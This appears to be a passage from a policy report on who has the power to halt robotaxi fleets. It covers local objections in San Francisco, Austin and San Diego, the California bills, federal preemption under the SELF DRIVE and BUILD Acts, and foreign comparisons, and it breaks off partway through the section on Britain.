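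A halt should usually begin with the company refusing new bookings. Cars with passengers could finish their trips or drop people off somewhere safe nearby, and empty cars could return to their depots in groups, avoiding fire stations and hospitals. The DMV's order should set a deadline for getting the cars off the streets and name someone at the company whom emergency officials can reach throughout. California's rules require a company to stop deploying the affected cars after a suspension, but do not specify how to return them to their depots.

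Sometimes the fault makes the drive home too dangerous. If an attacker had taken control of the cars' steering, for example, it would be better to stop them at once and accept blocked streets. If the fault affects only freeway driving, the cars can leave at the next safe exit and continue on surface streets, which is another advantage of a partial halt.

The April 2026 rules would solve only some of the problems from the power cut. They require a company to answer an emergency call within 30 seconds, so a dispatcher should not have to wait 53 minutes again. An emergency zone might help less, because a car that cannot cross an intersection without working signals may not be able to obey an order to leave.

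The new reports on immobilised cars may not show the full extent of a similar incident either. They cover cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves or drives them. A car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes and then drives away by itself may not count, even if it held up a fire engine.

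## What cities and school districts can do without permit power

Fire crews, transit staff and schools often see a driverless fleet's mistakes before state regulators hear about them, but their local governments usually cannot order the fleet to stop. In California, two state agencies control the permits, and Texas bars its cities from regulating driverless cars. Local officials have tried protests, tickets, videos and new legislation, mostly to persuade someone with more power to act.

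### San Francisco's objections

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city, according to *SB 915* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a bill on local control. By June, city officials and transport agencies were asking the state to delay the expansion of driverless taxis because of concerns about safety and congestion, Ionescu reported in *San Francisco Officials Want to Put the Brakes on Self-Driving Taxis* (2023).

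The fire department counted at least 85 incidents between January 2023 and February 2024 in which driverless cars hindered firefighters or emergency responses. Without a comparable count for ordinary cars, which also block fire engines, it is unclear whether driverless cars were worse. The city probably missed some incidents, because it learned of cars blocking traffic only from 911 calls and social media posts. State regulators had even less information, because companies with deployment permits did not have to tell the DMV when a car's driving system could not continue without help.

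On 10 August 2023, the CPUC, which licenses passenger services, voted to let Waymo and Cruise sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews again, and the DMV, which regulates driving, negotiated a reduction in the company's fleet. The city had warned of this kind of trouble for months, but it had raised its objections with the CPUC, and the DMV stepped in only after the expansion had gone wrong.

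San Francisco still has to ask the state for help. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted state officials about what could be done after Waymo's cars made traffic worse on 4 July 2026. The city could have closed streets to everyone, but outside an emergency it had no clear way to keep out only the driverless cars.

### Austin's school buses

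The Austin Independent School District had better evidence than San Francisco, because cameras on its buses film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, but it still found the problem late. Its bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, and the district reviewed its video only after the Atlanta case that led to the federal investigation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The videos showed that Waymo's cars had been illegally passing the district's buses since the first week of classes in August 2025.

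| Date | What happened | Violations the district had recorded by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assured the district by letter that it had software updates in place | 14 |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finished updating its cars | 19 |
| 20 November 2025 | The district demanded that Waymo stop driving at school hours | 19 |
| Early December 2025 | Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend service | 20 |
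| 14 January 2026 | The district repeated its request | 24 |

The counts come from the district and include violations it discovered later. Education Week (2026) gives 23 for January, so the exact total is slightly uncertain.

In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers demanded that the company keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. They asked for an answer the same day. They described a video in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

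Waymo refused. It believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The danger was real, but part of the district's argument was weak. The district told Waymo that five violations since 5 November showed the updates were not working. All 19 violations on its list had happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software.

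The district recorded three more violations in December and one on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo's cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week before the update and had about five in the two months after it, although schools were closed for some of that time. The update seems to have reduced violations but not ended them.

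The 12 January case also shows how hard it can be to judge a software fix from violations alone. Six vehicles passed the same stopped bus, and School Bus Fleet attributes the Waymo car's mistake to human error, which a software update might not have prevented. The National Transportation Safety Board published its first findings on the case in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

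Waymo could reasonably object that the school district's demand was too broad. It covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and nobody can guarantee that a fleet will never break a traffic law. A regulator could have tried a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops while children were boarding. But in November 2025 no Texas agency had a permit it could restrict, so Waymo could refuse the district's demand.

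It isn't clear what finally changed the cars' behaviour. Waymo reports no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and some violations may have gone uncited.

Austin's figures also leave much of the national problem unexplained. Most of the violations recorded there by mid-January happened before Waymo completed the update, but most of the incidents in NHTSA's count came afterwards, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). So many of the later incidents probably happened after January or in other cities. Atlanta's public schools recorded six incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, and asked Waymo not to offer rides during school hours.

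### San Diego and the appeal to the CPUC

San Diego officials began objecting to Waymo before it had carried any paying passengers there. In November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced its expansion to the city, the Taxi Advisory Committee of the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) voted to oppose it (Times of San Diego, 2025). The full MTS board followed in January 2026 with a 12–1 vote, and asked the legislature and the governor to restore "the right of communities to vote" on whether driverless cars may operate (Times of San Diego, 2026).

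The state approved Waymo's expansion anyway, and public rides began on 1 September, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). Two weeks later, the city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

MTS had warned in its protest that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolleys. On 17 November, eleven weeks after the launch, a Waymo car got stuck on the trolley tracks near a downtown station. It reversed off them through the lowered crossing gate, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that relies on press reports. The register lists damage to the gate but no collision with a train.

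News of California's freeway restriction broke the same day. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials cited both events when they called for more local control over how the cars operate. The restriction covered only freeways, so it did not apply to the tracks.

The San Diego officials had allies elsewhere in the state. According to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*, Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials had gathered at the CPUC's meeting in San Francisco on 29 October to seek more say for local governments when robotaxis arrive in their cities. The commission was writing new rules, including rules on when to speed up approvals, and faster approvals could give cities less time to object.

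The CPUC could give the demonstrators only part of what they wanted, because it controls the passenger service and not the driving.

### What each substitute achieved

San Francisco and San Diego both filed formal protests, but the state approved both expansions. San Diego's protest came too late to influence the DMV, which had approved the new driving areas almost eight weeks before the MTS board voted to protest. The CPUC's staff left road safety to the DMV. As a result, neither agency took MTS's warning about the trolley risk into account in its decision, though the protest did put that warning on record.

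Texas cities can still enforce parking and traffic law, and Austin had issued Waymo 83 tickets by July 2026. Carscoops reports that 64 of them were for the same kind of parking violation (*64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, 2026). Unlike a ticketed driver, who can park differently the next day, a fleet will repeat the mistake until the company changes its software or instructions.

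The fines are also too small to force that change. A school bus violation in Austin costs $300, so tickets for all 24 would have come to $7,200, slightly less than the CPUC charged Cruise for each day it withheld information. An assistant chief of the school district's police said that about 98% of those who received a school bus violation in the first semester did not get a second one. It is unfair to judge Waymo's repeat violations by that figure, because most people own one or two cars and Waymo owns a fleet.

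A ticket also has to reach someone who can act on it. In Austin, school bus notices are mailed to Waymo, the registered owner. In San Francisco, a Waymo car drove around in November 2026 with a city parking ticket stuck to its windshield, as Maxwell reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026). Tickets may be more useful as evidence. Waymo listed police citations in its school bus recall report, and NHTSA included citations from the Austin district in its summary of the incidents.

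**Airport and kerb access.** MTS also supported a ban on Waymo at San Diego International Airport, according to KGTV, and Axios San Diego confirms that it asked for one. MTS does not run the airport, so this too was only a request. An airport that controls its pick-up areas has leverage because it can set conditions on access to a popular destination. But a ban there would not keep the cars away from a fire station or a trolley crossing.

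A city can also influence driverless cars through its kerb rules, by moving a loading zone or forbidding stopping. These rules apply to every driver, so they are easier to defend where state law forbids special rules for driverless cars. But they inconvenience everyone, and they affect where a car stops more than how it drives.

San Francisco could ask the companies for data, but it could not suspend their permits if they refused. Unlike San Francisco, Austin had dated video from its own cameras and did not need Waymo's cooperation to get it. Other local governments could cheaply do the same by saving the video from cameras on fire engines, buses and trolleys. Video does not show which software version a car was running or why it made a mistake, but it can be enough for a regulator to demand that information from the company.

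**Lawsuits.** The Austin district told Waymo that it was considering all its legal options. Of the substitutes listed here, only a court order could force a company to stop, but it is also one of the hardest to get. The district would have had to persuade a judge that the danger was continuing, even though Waymo could point to its new software. Waymo could also have argued that keeping its cars off the road during school hours was the kind of local regulation that Texas prohibits. Suing a state agency over a permit is no easier. Courts generally ask whether the agency followed the law and had evidence for its decision, so a city can lose even if its concerns about the cars are justified.

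**Publicity** has probably achieved the most. The video from Atlanta led to a federal investigation and the discovery of Austin's cases. Austin then released its own videos, and NHTSA put the district's letter in its investigation file. The widely shared video of the police traffic break in November 2026 came days before the DMV's freeway restriction.

The effect of publicity is easy to overestimate. Waymo's engineers had identified the cause of the school bus fault in October 2025, before the district sent its demand, so the videos may have contributed more to the recall than to the repair. Dramatic incidents also attract more publicity. A car that passes a child in the road will get more attention than one that delays a bus by five minutes every morning, even if the delays affect far more people.

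### Two California bills

In 2024, the California legislature considered Senate Bill 915, by Senator Dave Cortese, which would have let cities with at least 250,000 people pass ordinances on driverless taxi and delivery services. These cities could have limited the number of cars and their hours, set maximum fares, inspected the cars and punished companies for traffic violations or obstruction. A smaller city could have adopted similar rules if it bordered one that had already done so.

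The bill did not allow a city to ban the safe operation of driverless cars. Cortese said he wanted cities to regulate them as they regulate taxis, according to El Observador's *Backlash after regulators permit robotaxis on LA, SF freeways* (2024). But a limit on hours is a restriction, not a ban, so a city in Austin's position could have used one to keep the cars away at school times. The bill left open what would happen if a city considered the cars unsafe and the DMV did not.

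It would also have been slow in an emergency. Cortese argued that local governments pass ordinances "on any given week", but an ordinary ordinance in California usually takes effect 30 days after a council adopts it. A council can act faster by passing an urgency ordinance, which generally needs a larger majority.

The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to nine. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis then recommended removing nearly all the local powers. It acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about the DMV and the CPUC but considered taxi rules a poor way to address them. Maximum fares, for example, protect people who hail a taxi without knowing the price, but a robotaxi app shows the fare in advance. The bill also put no limit on fines, so cities might have written tickets to raise money. The bill never became law.

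The committee's criticisms of fare limits and fines are persuasive, but they don't settle who should act when a car blocks a fire engine. The analysis also recommended dropping the provisions on sharing data with cities, on the grounds that a city without regulatory powers would not need them. That seems wrong, because a city that has to persuade the DMV to act needs good data even more than one that can act on its own.

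IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 1246, passed in 2026, allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires companies to have stronger remote and local support from 2028.

The penalty is too small to deter a large company. If an average ride costs $20, Waymo's California cars would earn $10,000 in about 14 minutes at their September 2026 ride rate. The time limit is a bigger weakness, since a house fire can become deadly in much less than half an hour. But the limit also gives companies a clear target. A company with enough local staff to reach any stalled car within 25 minutes would rarely pay the penalty, and its cars would block the street for less time. The law lets a local government punish an obstruction afterwards, but the state still decides whether to stop the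 fleet.

### Should cities have the power to halt?

Supporters of local power argue that cities learn of problems sooner. San Francisco's dispatchers heard about blocked fire engines, which the DMV's reporting rules did not cover, and San Diego's transit agency, MTS, foresaw the danger to its trolleys. Opponents can reply that a city could pass what it knows to a state agency, and that a city may see a problem without understanding it. Austin's school district was right that the cars were dangerous but too quick to conclude that the update had failed. The first reply would be stronger if the state had to respond, since San Diego's experience suggests that a city can send a relevant warning to both agencies and still not get a decision.

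Cities also suffer much of the harm directly. If a driverless car delays an ambulance, a local patient waits and a local crew has to deal with the car. But the people who would lose from a halt are often local too. The National Federation of the Blind of California and the United Spinal Association opposed SB 915, while Disability Rights California supported it. A council would have to weigh the fire department's complaints against the independence the service gives some disabled residents. It might do this well, since firefighters and disabled residents can both attend its meetings.

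The accountability argument for local control is that voters can remove a mayor or council that makes a bad decision. State officials are also accountable, through the governor and the legislature, but San Francisco has only about 2% of California's population, so a governor could ignore its complaints with little political risk. Accountability is also an argument against local control when a service covers a region, because San Francisco's council could halt cars that people in neighbouring cities rely on, and those people could not vote it out.

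The most practical objection to local rules is that they could divide a service at every city line. San José Spotlight reported that when Waymo expanded south from San Francisco towards Sunnyvale, it entered parts of San Mateo County, where officials were uneasy but had no authority over the cars. If each city on the way could set its own hours and fleet limits, a legal trip might become illegal halfway through. The industry's trade association and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a city with strict rules could shut out a service that both state agencies had approved.

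Supporters answer that driverless cars already follow digital maps of where they may go, so a company could program an exclusion around a school or a fire station far more easily than it could retrain thousands of human drivers. SB 915 also required smaller neighbours to keep their rules substantially consistent with the larger city's. This approach works for restrictions on a few streets or hours, but not for a limit on the number of cars, because the same car may serve five cities in an afternoon.

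Opponents also worry about local rivals, and they have good reason to in San Diego. The campaign there began in a taxi committee. MTS runs buses and trolleys that compete with robotaxis for passengers, and it also regulates taxis and other hired cars for ten cities (KPBS, 2026). The president of the local taxi workers' union called Waymo unfair competition. If MTS could halt the cars, Waymo would have grounds to suspect that a safety order was really meant to protect taxi drivers.

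A rival can still be right about safety, as the incident on the trolley tracks showed. State regulators can also lean too far towards the companies. After a crash in 2022 injured two people and led Cruise to recall 80 cars, the DMV approved longer hours and higher speeds for the company, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. The approval shows why some cities are reluctant to rely on the DMV alone, though it does not prove that the DMV was favoring the industry, since the police mostly blamed the other driver for the crash. The sensible precaution is to require whoever orders a halt to publish the evidence, so that others can judge it whatever the motive. Protecting drivers' jobs may be a legitimate goal, but a legislature should debate it openly instead of leaving a city to pursue it through safety orders.

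The last objection, that cities lack expertise, is a strong argument against letting them decide when a whole fleet is safe to return. Few could assess a safety case or tell whether a software update had fixed a fault, and it would be wasteful for each to hire people who could. The objection is much weaker against letting a fire chief keep the cars off one street for a day, or a school district keep them away from its bus stops for a week while the state examines the video. Those decisions depend mainly on knowing where the fire engines and children are, and local officials know that better than the DMV.

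## When Congress would take the power from the states

The industry was asking Congress to limit California's power over driverless cars while San Diego's council was asking the state to share that power with cities. Three bills on vehicle safety or driverless vehicles advanced in the House in 2026, but none had become law by early December. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, could make it much harder for a state to halt a robotaxi fleet.

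### What the SELF DRIVE Act would forbid

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act on 5 February 2026. The introduced text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would require every maker of a driverless car to have a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, which California already requires. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain and the company's hazard analyses. It would also have to explain how the car responds to a potential crash, deals with pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and obeys state and local traffic law.

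Under a draft bill from January 2026, the company would write the safety case and decide for itself whether it was good enough. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it before the cars went on the road, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

If a company has a safety case, the bill would stop states and cities from enforcing any law that "prohibits in whole or in part" making the cars for sale, selling them, importing them or introducing them into interstate commerce. States also could not require their own reports of serious crashes. On these matters, they could enforce rules identical to the federal ones but not stricter ones.

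The bill would add a requirement in Texas, which does not review safety cases. But in California, it could replace the DMV's review with a document that the company keeps on file until NHTSA asks for it.

The savings clause leaves states and cities their authority over traffic law, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, environmental law and general consumer protection. Injured people could still sue for damages. The clause does not mention operating permits or the power to suspend them.

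### Could a state still suspend a permit after a crash?

If a driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, as Cruise's car did in 2023, the DMV might want to suspend the company's permit the next morning. If the company had a safety case, a judge would have to decide whether the suspension prohibited any of the activities on the bill's list.

Sidley thinks states may still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence, because everything on the list concerns how a car reaches the market. Sidley was writing about the January draft, but the introduced bill has the same list. Existing federal law also supports this reading. It uses almost the same words to forbid the sale of new vehicles that do not meet federal standards, and it deals with vehicles already on the road separately, through recalls. If Congress wanted to protect how the cars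 operate, it could add "operating" to the list.

A company could answer that it introduces robotaxis to the market by putting them into service. Waymo runs its cars in its own service and does not sell them to the public, so an order not to use them is in practice an order not to introduce them. The words "in whole or in part" strengthen this argument. Sidley expects the bill to override much of the existing state and local regulation. It names permit requirements among the rules at risk, and if a state could not require a permit, it would have none to suspend.

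Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If a state could halt only the cars already in use, it might stop those 4,000 and still have to admit 16,000 new ones with the same faulty software. A judge would probably want to avoid that strange result, but could do so by letting the state stop either every car or none.

The bill would also order NHTSA to issue a federal standard on safety cases by 30 September 2027. Under existing law, once a federal standard is in effect, a state's standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance must be identical to it. A company could argue that a safety case covers everything about how the car drives, and that California's "unreasonable risk" test is therefore a competing standard. The savings clause might not help the state, because it limits only the bill's own preemption paragraph, not the older law. The same argument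 could arise without the bill, since the Trump administration is already working on federal requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Sidley's reading fits the words of the bill better, at least for cars that are already carrying passengers. But a state could not be confident of winning in court, and it would need an answer within days. A company could ask a federal judge to block the suspension while the case continued, and if the judge agreed, the cars would be back on the road before the courts had decided what the bill meant. That risk might lead a cautious agency not to order a suspension.

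The state would also have trouble checking whether the company qualified for protection. The planned federal standard would require a safety case for each version of the driving system. If a faulty update caused the crash, the state might suspect that the company had never completed a safety case for that version, but the bill requires companies to show their safety cases on request to NHTSA, not to states.

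States could try to use the powers in the savings clause instead:

| What a state might do | Would the power survive? |
|---|---|
| Ticket a car for passing a stopped school bus | Yes, as traffic law |
| Cancel the cars' registrations | Possibly, though a judge might see it as a ban in disguise |
| Keep the cars out of a crowded district at rush hour | Probably, as congestion management |
| Bar the cars from freeways because they endanger road workers | Uncertain, for the same reasons as a suspension |
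| Require a permit before the first car arrives | Doubtful |
| Require a report when a car stalls without hitting anything | Yes, because the bill bars only reports of serious crashes |

California used registration this way against Uber in 2016, but it is a clumsy substitute for a suspension. Nobody may drive an unregistered car on a public road, so the state could not let the cars keep operating with a human driver.

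A state could also write a halt into its traffic law. For example, the law could bar a driving system from driving during school hours for a month after it illegally passes several school buses. This resembles how states treat human drivers, who can lose their licences for repeated violations. However, it would not fit every case. Cruise's car pulled over after the collision, as its designers intended, and it is not obvious which traffic law that broke.

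### Crash reports that arrive after the suspension

The bill is much clearer about crash reports. It would bar states from requiring reports of a "covered crash", a category that matches the serious crashes companies must now report to NHTSA within five days. Companies would instead report these crashes to a new federal database within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of receiving notice of it, whichever was later.

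Under this rule, Cruise could have waited until 1 November to report its crash of 2 October 2023. Its staff knew about the crash within hours, so the ten-day period would have ended in mid-October, but the rule uses the later of the two dates. California's DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October, eight days before the report would have been due. Once companies had to comply with the new rule, the bill would stop NHTSA's current order, which has a five-day deadline, from applying to driverless cars.

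The DMV might still have learned of the dragging in time, because the bill would not stop other agencies, journalists or city officials from telling it what they knew. But the DMV would then have needed to get the video. The bill would bar any state requirement to "report information" about a covered crash, and a company could argue that this includes a demand for video after the crash. The state would reply that collecting evidence for an investigation is different from requiring routine reports. If the company won, the DMV could ask for the video but could not punish a refusal.

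Because the bar applies only to covered crashes, it also has the odd effect of letting a state require a report when a driverless car scrapes a parked van but not when one kills a pedestrian.

In return, the bill would give state agencies access to the federal data "in a timely manner". This would be an improvement, because NHTSA cannot now share the confidential parts of a crash report with states. The bill's definition of a state agency includes equivalent local agencies, so a city transport department might also get access. Companies would have to file quarterly reports of the miles their cars had driven for at least five years, which would help regulators compare crash rates.

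But the bill sets no deadline for giving states the data, and states can't get a report until the company files it. Reports must include the time and place, the vehicles, the injuries and a summary of the circumstances, but they don't have to include the software version or any video. State agencies would have to keep companies' confidential information secret, so a state that used the data to justify a halt might not be able to publish all its reasons.

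Congress could fix most of this without bringing back separate state reports. It could keep the five-day deadline and have the database immediately forward each report to the state where the crash happened.

### Three bills and one highway law

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026. All the Democrats voted against it, while the 11 other vehicle safety bills passed by voice vote, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had released the January draft with Latta but withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Smart Cities Dive reported that she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. Earlier versions of the act, in 2017 and 2021, did not become law.

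On 21 May, the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The bill covers matters such as dangerous electronic door latches and misleading claims about automation, according to Consumer Reports. It has no major provisions on driverless vehicles (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026), so it would leave states' power over robotaxis much as it is. The committee left the dispute over preemption out of the bill, so the large majority is not evidence of agreement on that issue.

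The next day, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks. Only the committee had passed the bill, despite the title of Peters and colleagues' article. The full House had neither debated nor voted on it by 6 November, when Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, wrote that the House was unlikely to do so with fewer than 20 working days left. Davis writes for Transportation for America, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, but the lack of time is a problem whatever the bill's merits.

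The BUILD Act matters to robotaxis because supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act hoped to attach their bill to the same package. By mid-June, the Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill, according to Peters and colleagues, though its leaders said they would keep trying. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill, which would cover both cars and trucks.

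Congress avoided a deadline in September by extending the existing highway law until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Another extension would continue highway funding without settling anything about driverless vehicles. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

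Democrats will then control the House. Rick Larsen, who is expected to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act, according to Davis, so the truck provisions could return. The SELF DRIVE Act has worse prospects in its current form because no Democrat on the subcommittee voted for it.

### A narrower approach for trucks

The BUILD Act's truck framework covers vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. It would not apply to most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. It would require a safety case showing that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and it would largely write NHTSA's existing crash reporting requirements into law. If both bills passed as written, a company might have five days to report a fatal crash involving a driverless truck but 30 days for one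 involving a driverless taxi.

The truck framework would limit state power less than the SELF DRIVE Act would. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can already override a state truck safety rule that goes further than the federal one. It must first find that the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. The BUILD Act would make clear that this power also covers driverless trucks.

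This procedure puts the burden on whoever wants to remove the state rule. If California suspended a truck company's permit after a crash, the company could not use this law to challenge the state's rule in court. It would have to persuade the federal agency to open a proceeding, and the trucks would presumably stay parked until the agency decided.

The agency has rarely used the power. In 2018, it overrode California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the court relied on a doctrine, since abandoned, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Sidley therefore expects states to keep considerable leeway, but warns that an energetic regulator could use the power more often.

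Supporters describe the framework as stronger than this. Representative Vince Fong, the California Republican behind the truck provisions, presented them as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers" in his office's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). His original bill, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), did have a section preempting such laws. Sidley's account of the committee's version is more convincing because it identifies the clause and explains how it would work. The committee's bill would even require a human on board when a truck carries hazardous materials or a bus mainly carries children.

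The two bills would limit the states most where the federal government is least able to act in their place. A truck company would still be subject to emergency powers held by both the state and the federal motor carrier agency. A robotaxi company might face no emergency power from either level of government, because the SELF DRIVE Act would not give NHTSA one.

### One standard or fifty

Driverless car companies want Congress to replace what they call a patchwork of state rules. According to Legis1, Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the SELF DRIVE Act would provide the "regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide". A Honda representative also supported a single national standard.

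The argument for federal control is strong for car design. If one state required a steering wheel and another required a particular sensor, a company would have to build different cars or fit every car with everything that any state demanded. Separate state reviews of the same software also cost money, which a small company can afford less easily than Waymo can, and they may not find more faults. Nearly 40,000 people died on US roads in 2024. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, then when a state keeps them out for no good reason, some of its residents will die in crashes that could have been avoided.

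A company can comply with a state's halt without building a different car. Waymo could have complied with California's freeway restriction by changing where its software drove in that state.

Differences between states are a bigger problem for trucks than for taxis. A load going from Dallas to Los Angeles normally crosses New Mexico and Arizona, and a suspension in either state would block that route. A suspension in New Mexico would not affect a taxi ride across Phoenix. If these differences were the only concern, Congress would have more reason to limit state halts for trucks than for taxis, yet the two bills do the opposite.

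Opponents of the SELF DRIVE Act object to both the state powers it would remove and the federal rules that would replace them. Legis1 reports that the National Governors Association was concerned about the bill's effect on states' regulatory authority, and that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it "deeply flawed legislation". Democrats on the subcommittee thought it premature to override the states.

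The best reason to agree with them is that the federal government has no emergency power to halt the cars. NHTSA could not have used its recall power to issue the orders that California issued against Cruise and Waymo. The bill would let NHTSA investigate whether a company's safety case was adequate, but the cars would keep running during the investigation.

NHTSA might also struggle to prove that a safety case is inadequate. Federal vehicle standards must use objective terms, and courts enforce this strictly, according to Sidley. But the bill uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" to describe what the cars must be able to do. If a car hesitates for three seconds before making way for a fire engine, the company and NHTSA could reasonably disagree about whether it responded appropriately. The bill allows NHTSA to define these abilities more precisely, but until the agency does,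 a dispute could take a long time to resolve.

The bill contains two smaller safeguards. A driverless car would have to stop safely and let its passengers out when they command it to. Passengers could stop only the car they are in, so this would not protect a road worker in front of another car. When NHTSA authorises commercial tests of vehicles that do not meet federal standards, it could also limit the number of cars, the mileage and the duration. A fleet that meets those standards would not need this authorisation, so these limits would not apply to it.

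Critics can still overstate what the states would lose. Some states have never reviewed driverless cars before deployment, and a mandatory safety case would give NHTSA something to examine there. Police everywhere could still write tickets. But the bill would improve oversight in permissive states while weakening it in the strictest ones. Congress could avoid that weakening by making the safety case a minimum that states could exceed.

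### National design rules with a state brake

Congress could set the design rules for driverless cars and leave emergency suspensions to the states. Companies would have one set of federal requirements for sensors, brakes, controls and safety cases. States could not add their own requirements, but each could stop the cars on its own roads when their behaviour posed an immediate danger.

This would take one more item in the savings clause. It could provide that a state may suspend or restrict driverless vehicles on its roads if it finds an imminent hazard, whether or not the manufacturer has a safety case. The item should cover every car with the same fault, including cars not yet in service, so that a company could not replace a halted fleet with new cars running the same software. It should also let the state demand the video, driving logs and software version for any incident it is investigating.

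The industry would worry that states might use emergency orders to impose design rules. A state could suspend a fleet after a crash in fog and refuse to lift the suspension until the company installed a sensor made by a local manufacturer. To prevent this, the law could let states specify what the cars must do but not which parts they must use. California could require proof that the cars stay out of closed lanes, for example, and leave the company to choose between better cameras, better maps and better software. Sometimes only one part would solve the problem, and then the order would amount to a design rule. That would still be acceptable if the state could show that the cars were dangerous without that part.

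Companies could also object that more regulators would make more mistakes. Suppose a fleet operates in ten states of equal size, and each state has a 5% chance of ordering a needless halt each year. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is about 40%. A single federal regulator with the same error rate would have only a 5% chance of ordering one, but its order would stop the whole fleet. If the halts lasted equally long, the average loss of service would be the same. State halts would be smaller and more frequent, which is easier for passengers to cope with but more annoying for a company that has to answer ten agencies.

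In practice, the states' decisions would not be independent. Other states might copy the first state's order, and a company might pause everywhere, as Waymo did on freeways. The first state's early action would make people elsewhere safer if it was right, but it could also spread a mistake.

Alternatively, Congress could give NHTSA an emergency power like the motor carrier agency's and then limit the states' powers. This would answer the complaint that nobody could stop a dangerous fleet quickly, and it would protect people in states that have no emergency power of their own. But everyone would then depend on one agency, which took almost a year to start investigating whether Waymo's school bus fix had worked. Congress could instead give NHTSA the power first and see how the agency uses it before deciding whether the states still need theirs.

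## How Britain, Germany and civil aviation divide the power

Britain is giving its national government nearly all the power to halt driverless cars, including an emergency power that NHTSA lacks. In Germany, a federal agency approves the vehicle and another authority, usually a state one, approves where it may drive. In civil aviation, each country can keep an aircraft out of its airspace even if the country that certified it thinks it is safe.

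| Arrangement | Who can stop the system | How fast | If another authority disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026 pilots | The transport secretary | At once, if urgent | A city can refuse a taxi-like service before it starts, but cannot suspend it later |
| Britain, full scheme planned for 2027 | The transport secretary, who will control the vehicle as well as the service | At once, if urgent, even on suspicion | The same, unless Parliament or ministers give cities more power |
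| Germany | The federal agency for the vehicle, the area authority for the roads | The federal agency can suspend during an inquiry | The cars need both approvals, so either authority can stop them |
| Civil aviation | Each country, in its own airspace | At once | The aircraft can keep flying elsewhere |

### Britain: cities can refuse a service but not suspend it

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates an authorisation for the vehicle and a permit for the passenger service. In England the transport secretary will decide on both, whereas California divides these decisions between the DMV and the CPUC. In Scotland and Wales, devolved ministers control permits for taxi-like services.

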